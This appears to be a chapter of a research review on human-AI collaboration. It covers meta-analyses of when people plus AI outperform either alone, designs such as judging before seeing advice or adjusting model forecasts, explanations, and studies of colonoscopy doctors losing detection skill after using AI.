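Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. They compared people using AI with people alone, and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. To put different kinds of scores on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

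People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which of them was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of these cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

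Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. The last two rows of the table add a rough calculation, which assumes people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% right | 81% right |
| AI alone | 73% right | 73% right |
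| People with AI | 69% right | 90% right |
| Cases in 100 that only the AI would get right | about 33 | about 14 |
| Cases in 100 that only the people would get right | about 15 | about 22 |

With AI, people gained 14 right answers out of a possible 33 on the reviews, and 9 out of a possible 14 on the birds. So they seem to have made better use of the AI on the birds, the task they were better at, even though they had less to gain from it there. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People's mistakes and the AI's were probably somewhat related, so the calculation only shows that this explanation is plausible.

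The pattern fits the dermatologists, who finished far less accurate than their AI. It also suggests that the important factor is people's skill relative to the model they are using. A veteran whose skill hasn't declined may still lose the advantage when a better model is introduced.

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies and add them to the analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report its results for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The new analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers ran only small checks on the agents' work, so some of the numbers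 could be wrong, but errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern by chance.

Results were better when people and the AI did separate parts of a task. This was only a correlation, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, the result is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to send some X-rays to the AI and others to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

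### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making people record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation can protect them from bad advice. They have to examine the evidence themselves, and they then have an answer to compare with the AI's. Someone who sees the recommendation first may look mainly for reasons to agree.

A trial published in September 2026 tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom were in the main analysis. In six of the 12 classroom scenarios, the AI recommended the plan experts had chosen, and in the other six it recommended a misleading one. One group recorded a judgement before seeing each recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason for it matched the experts'.

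When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged before seeing it (confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). For example, if 40% of answers were right in the group that saw the recommendation first, about 56% would be right in the group that judged first. Trainees who judged first were also much less likely to copy a misleading recommendation completely.

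When the recommendation was good, judging first may have made people slightly less likely to be right. Their odds of a right answer were 0.82 times those of the group that saw the recommendation first, though the interval, from 0.60 to 1.13, includes no difference. If 70% of the recommendation-first group had been right on these scenarios, about 66% of the judge-first group would have been. With these example figures, judging first would lead to more right answers overall only if the AI were misleading in more than about one case in five. It was misleading in half of the trial's scenarios, far more often than most people would tolerate at work.

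The trainees were novices, and there is less evidence on experienced people. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. It concludes that AI may help most when it interrupts people's thinking least. An extra step could annoy experts who already have a routine, although the hospital radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues studied formed an opinion first without being told to.

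Experts may also hold too firmly to a first answer, as the dermatologists did. The quiz players also answered first but were much more willing to change, perhaps because they often had no answer of their own to defend. Answering first may therefore do more harm than good for someone who already resists advice.

### Letting people adjust the output

In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiment, people had to take all of a model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same researchers, tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could change its output. The researchers thought that people reject such models because they can't bear to let inevitable mistakes through, and that they might accept a model if they could fix its mistakes.

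In the first study, 288 people forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They knew that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts. One group had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Two other groups had the same choice, but one could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and the other could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

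People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. In a second study, the size of the permitted change made little difference, and people seemed to want some control, even if it was slight. In a third study, those who could adjust the forecasts thought more highly of the model and were more likely to choose it again.

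A tight limit on how far people can adjust a model's forecasts also limits the harm they can do. Someone who can move each forecast by no more than 10 percentiles can't add more than 10 to the model's average error, however poor their judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had received feedback on their forecasts did better in the long run with a limit than without one. But a limit also blocks the rare large correction. A forecaster who learns that a student slept through half the test knows something the model didn't take into account, and may need to move the forecast by much more than 10 percentiles.

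The participants in the first study were 22 years old on average and had no special experience of forecasting test scores. The closest evidence from professionals comes from the spare-parts chain, where profit rose when buyers could change the demand forecast but the algorithm still set the stock levels. That experiment measured the value of the buyers' changes, but didn't test whether being able to make them persuaded reluctant buyers to use the algorithm. Veterans like those in the Indian IT department, who objected to running a whole repair blindly, would be good participants for such a test.

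This remedy may not have much to do with algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another person's forecasts when they could adjust them. Experienced professionals discount advice from people too, so the remedy could still work for them, but it would be addressing a general reluctance to give up control.

### Explaining the output

Explanations are supposed to let people compare a model's reasoning with their own. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people think aloud as they made this comparison. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from their online biographies. The researchers use "intuition" more broadly than Simon did, to include any belief or rule of thumb a person brings to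 the task.

Participants used three kinds of intuition to decide that the AI was wrong:

- **Intuition about the outcome.** One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot because the job is tough, so he ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- **Intuition about features**, meaning the facts the AI uses. A participant might think that the AI had given too much weight to age, or that "adjunct" in a biography mattered more than "university".
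- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** A participant might see signs that this was a kind of case the AI couldn't handle, and so trust its prediction less.

Each participant saw two types of explanation. One showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction, using bars for the income profiles and coloured highlights for the biographies. The other showed two similar people from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each. The AI was right on 10 of each participant's 16 cases.

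The feature explanations didn't improve people's decisions and made them follow more of the AI's mistakes. One participant said the highlights led him to scan the coloured words and read less, which would have left him with little intuition to compare with the prediction. People who felt unsure also tended to accept the prediction when they saw nothing obviously wrong with the explanation. The examples reduced over-reliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone.

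This may be partly because the examples gave participants new information, the right answers for two similar people. But participants can't simply have copied those answers, because copying the answer for the more similar person would have been right only about 60% of the time. They had to work out whether the people in the examples were similar in ways that mattered.

Chen and colleagues chose tasks that needed no special expertise. Many participants knew a lot about machine learning, but none had been chosen for experience in guessing salaries. An expert in the task would presumably have stronger intuitions about features and could get more from either type of explanation. The qualified radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' experiment used good and bad feedback somewhat better than students did, but they saw a heat map before the model's answer, so it isn't clear how much the explanation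 contributed.

Pooled results are mixed on whether explanations help. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the newer one Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Generative models can explain themselves in ordinary language and answer questions, which might help but might also make a bad recommendation more persuasive, as the analysts' experience with their agent suggests.

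### Showing people their own record

If experienced people trust their own judgement too much, showing them how often they and the model have been right might help. No study seems to have tested this directly on professionals who keep a running record beside a model's, although hurricane forecasters already have published scores of that kind. The nearest laboratory evidence isn't encouraging, since the novices studied by Dietvorst and colleagues often avoided a model they had seen beat them. Sieck and Arkes had more success when they showed novices how their confidence compared with their results.

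The expert in the example with 100 cases would learn more from a score for the 21 disagreements with the model than from an overall score. A record could also separate kinds of cases, so that a parts buyer might learn to override the model on new parts and accept its advice on old ones.

Disagreements build up slowly. The expert was right in 8 of those 21 disagreements, but with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the record couldn't show whether overriding was a good idea. After 1,000 cases and 210 disagreements, the range would shrink to roughly 31% to 45%. A bail judge could never compile such a record. A busy radiologist might see that many cases in a few weeks, but somebody would have to establish the right answer for each.

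Some hospitals already measure individual doctors' performance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a programme at her hospital that reports how often each doctor finds growths in the bowel and helps those with low rates to improve. The hospital doesn't currently use AI for this work, so the reports don't compare doctors with a model. But such records could show whether a doctor is getting worse, which a comparison with a model would miss.

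### Endoscopists without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Doctors remove growths called adenomas because some would turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI tools can help by drawing a box around a suspected growth on the screen.

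*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the tool arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

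Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. With the AI switched on, the rate in those months was 25.3%, still lower than before anyone used the tool.

The doctors may have come to depend on the box and searched less actively without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when they had AI. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall.

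Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, which Zhou considers an important gap. Zhou also points out that it isn't clear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to a colonoscopy without AI.

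Two other details make the result less alarming. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as you would expect if chance had temporarily raised some of those rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so if the doctors did get worse, they may mainly have missed smaller growths.

### What later studies found

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. They classed doctors as experienced if they had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

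| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly worse after using it than before. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so they don't rule out a meaningful loss. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

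Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might then be a temporary change in attention that disappears once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, which could be the ones the Polish doctors were missing.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer comparison at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. It found no decline in unaided detection over three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them. Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese doctors worked both with and without AI, so switching between the two doesn't always reduce unaided detection.

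A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Doctors found larger adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the cancer rate was more than double. The hospital didn't randomly assign patients, so the difference may have another cause, but a doctor can find more growths overall and still find fewer of the serious ones.

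### Keeping the ability to override

People disagree about whether it matters if doctors lose a skill that a machine can replace. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. Eric Poon of Duke Health is more concerned about what happens when the AI isn't available, and asks which skills doctors need to keep.

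Chehade's example is a good reason not to preserve every old skill. But open surgery was a backup for a newer method, and surgeons could usually see when that method had failed. To override an AI, a doctor must first notice that it is wrong, as when an endoscopist spots a growth it missed, and that takes the same skill the AI is replacing.

A loss of skill doesn't have to be large to matter. In the example with 100 cases, the selective expert corrected seven of the model's mistakes and introduced three, getting 89 right to the model's 85. If the expert got out of practice and corrected only three mistakes while still introducing three, the total would fall to 85. The expert would still look busy and independent, overriding the model six times in every 100 cases, but would be no more accurate than the model alone.

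People working with a good model also have less chance to notice their skill declining. A doctor who finds a growth after the AI has marked it doesn't learn whether they would have found it alone. People most need the skill when the model is wrong, but a good model is wrong too rarely to give them much practice.

Regular work without AI, the obvious precaution, may not be enough if the Polish result is right, because those doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI during the months when their detection rate fell. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in Scientific American that there is no established solution yet. Hospitals could at least record unaided detection rates separately to notice a fall.

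Judging a case before seeing the model's advice might also help, where the work allows it. A radiologist who reads each X-ray before seeing the AI's output practises on every case and can find out afterwards what they missed. An endoscopist can't easily do this with a tool that marks growths on live video, but could work without it on some days and watch the recordings later with the AI switched on.
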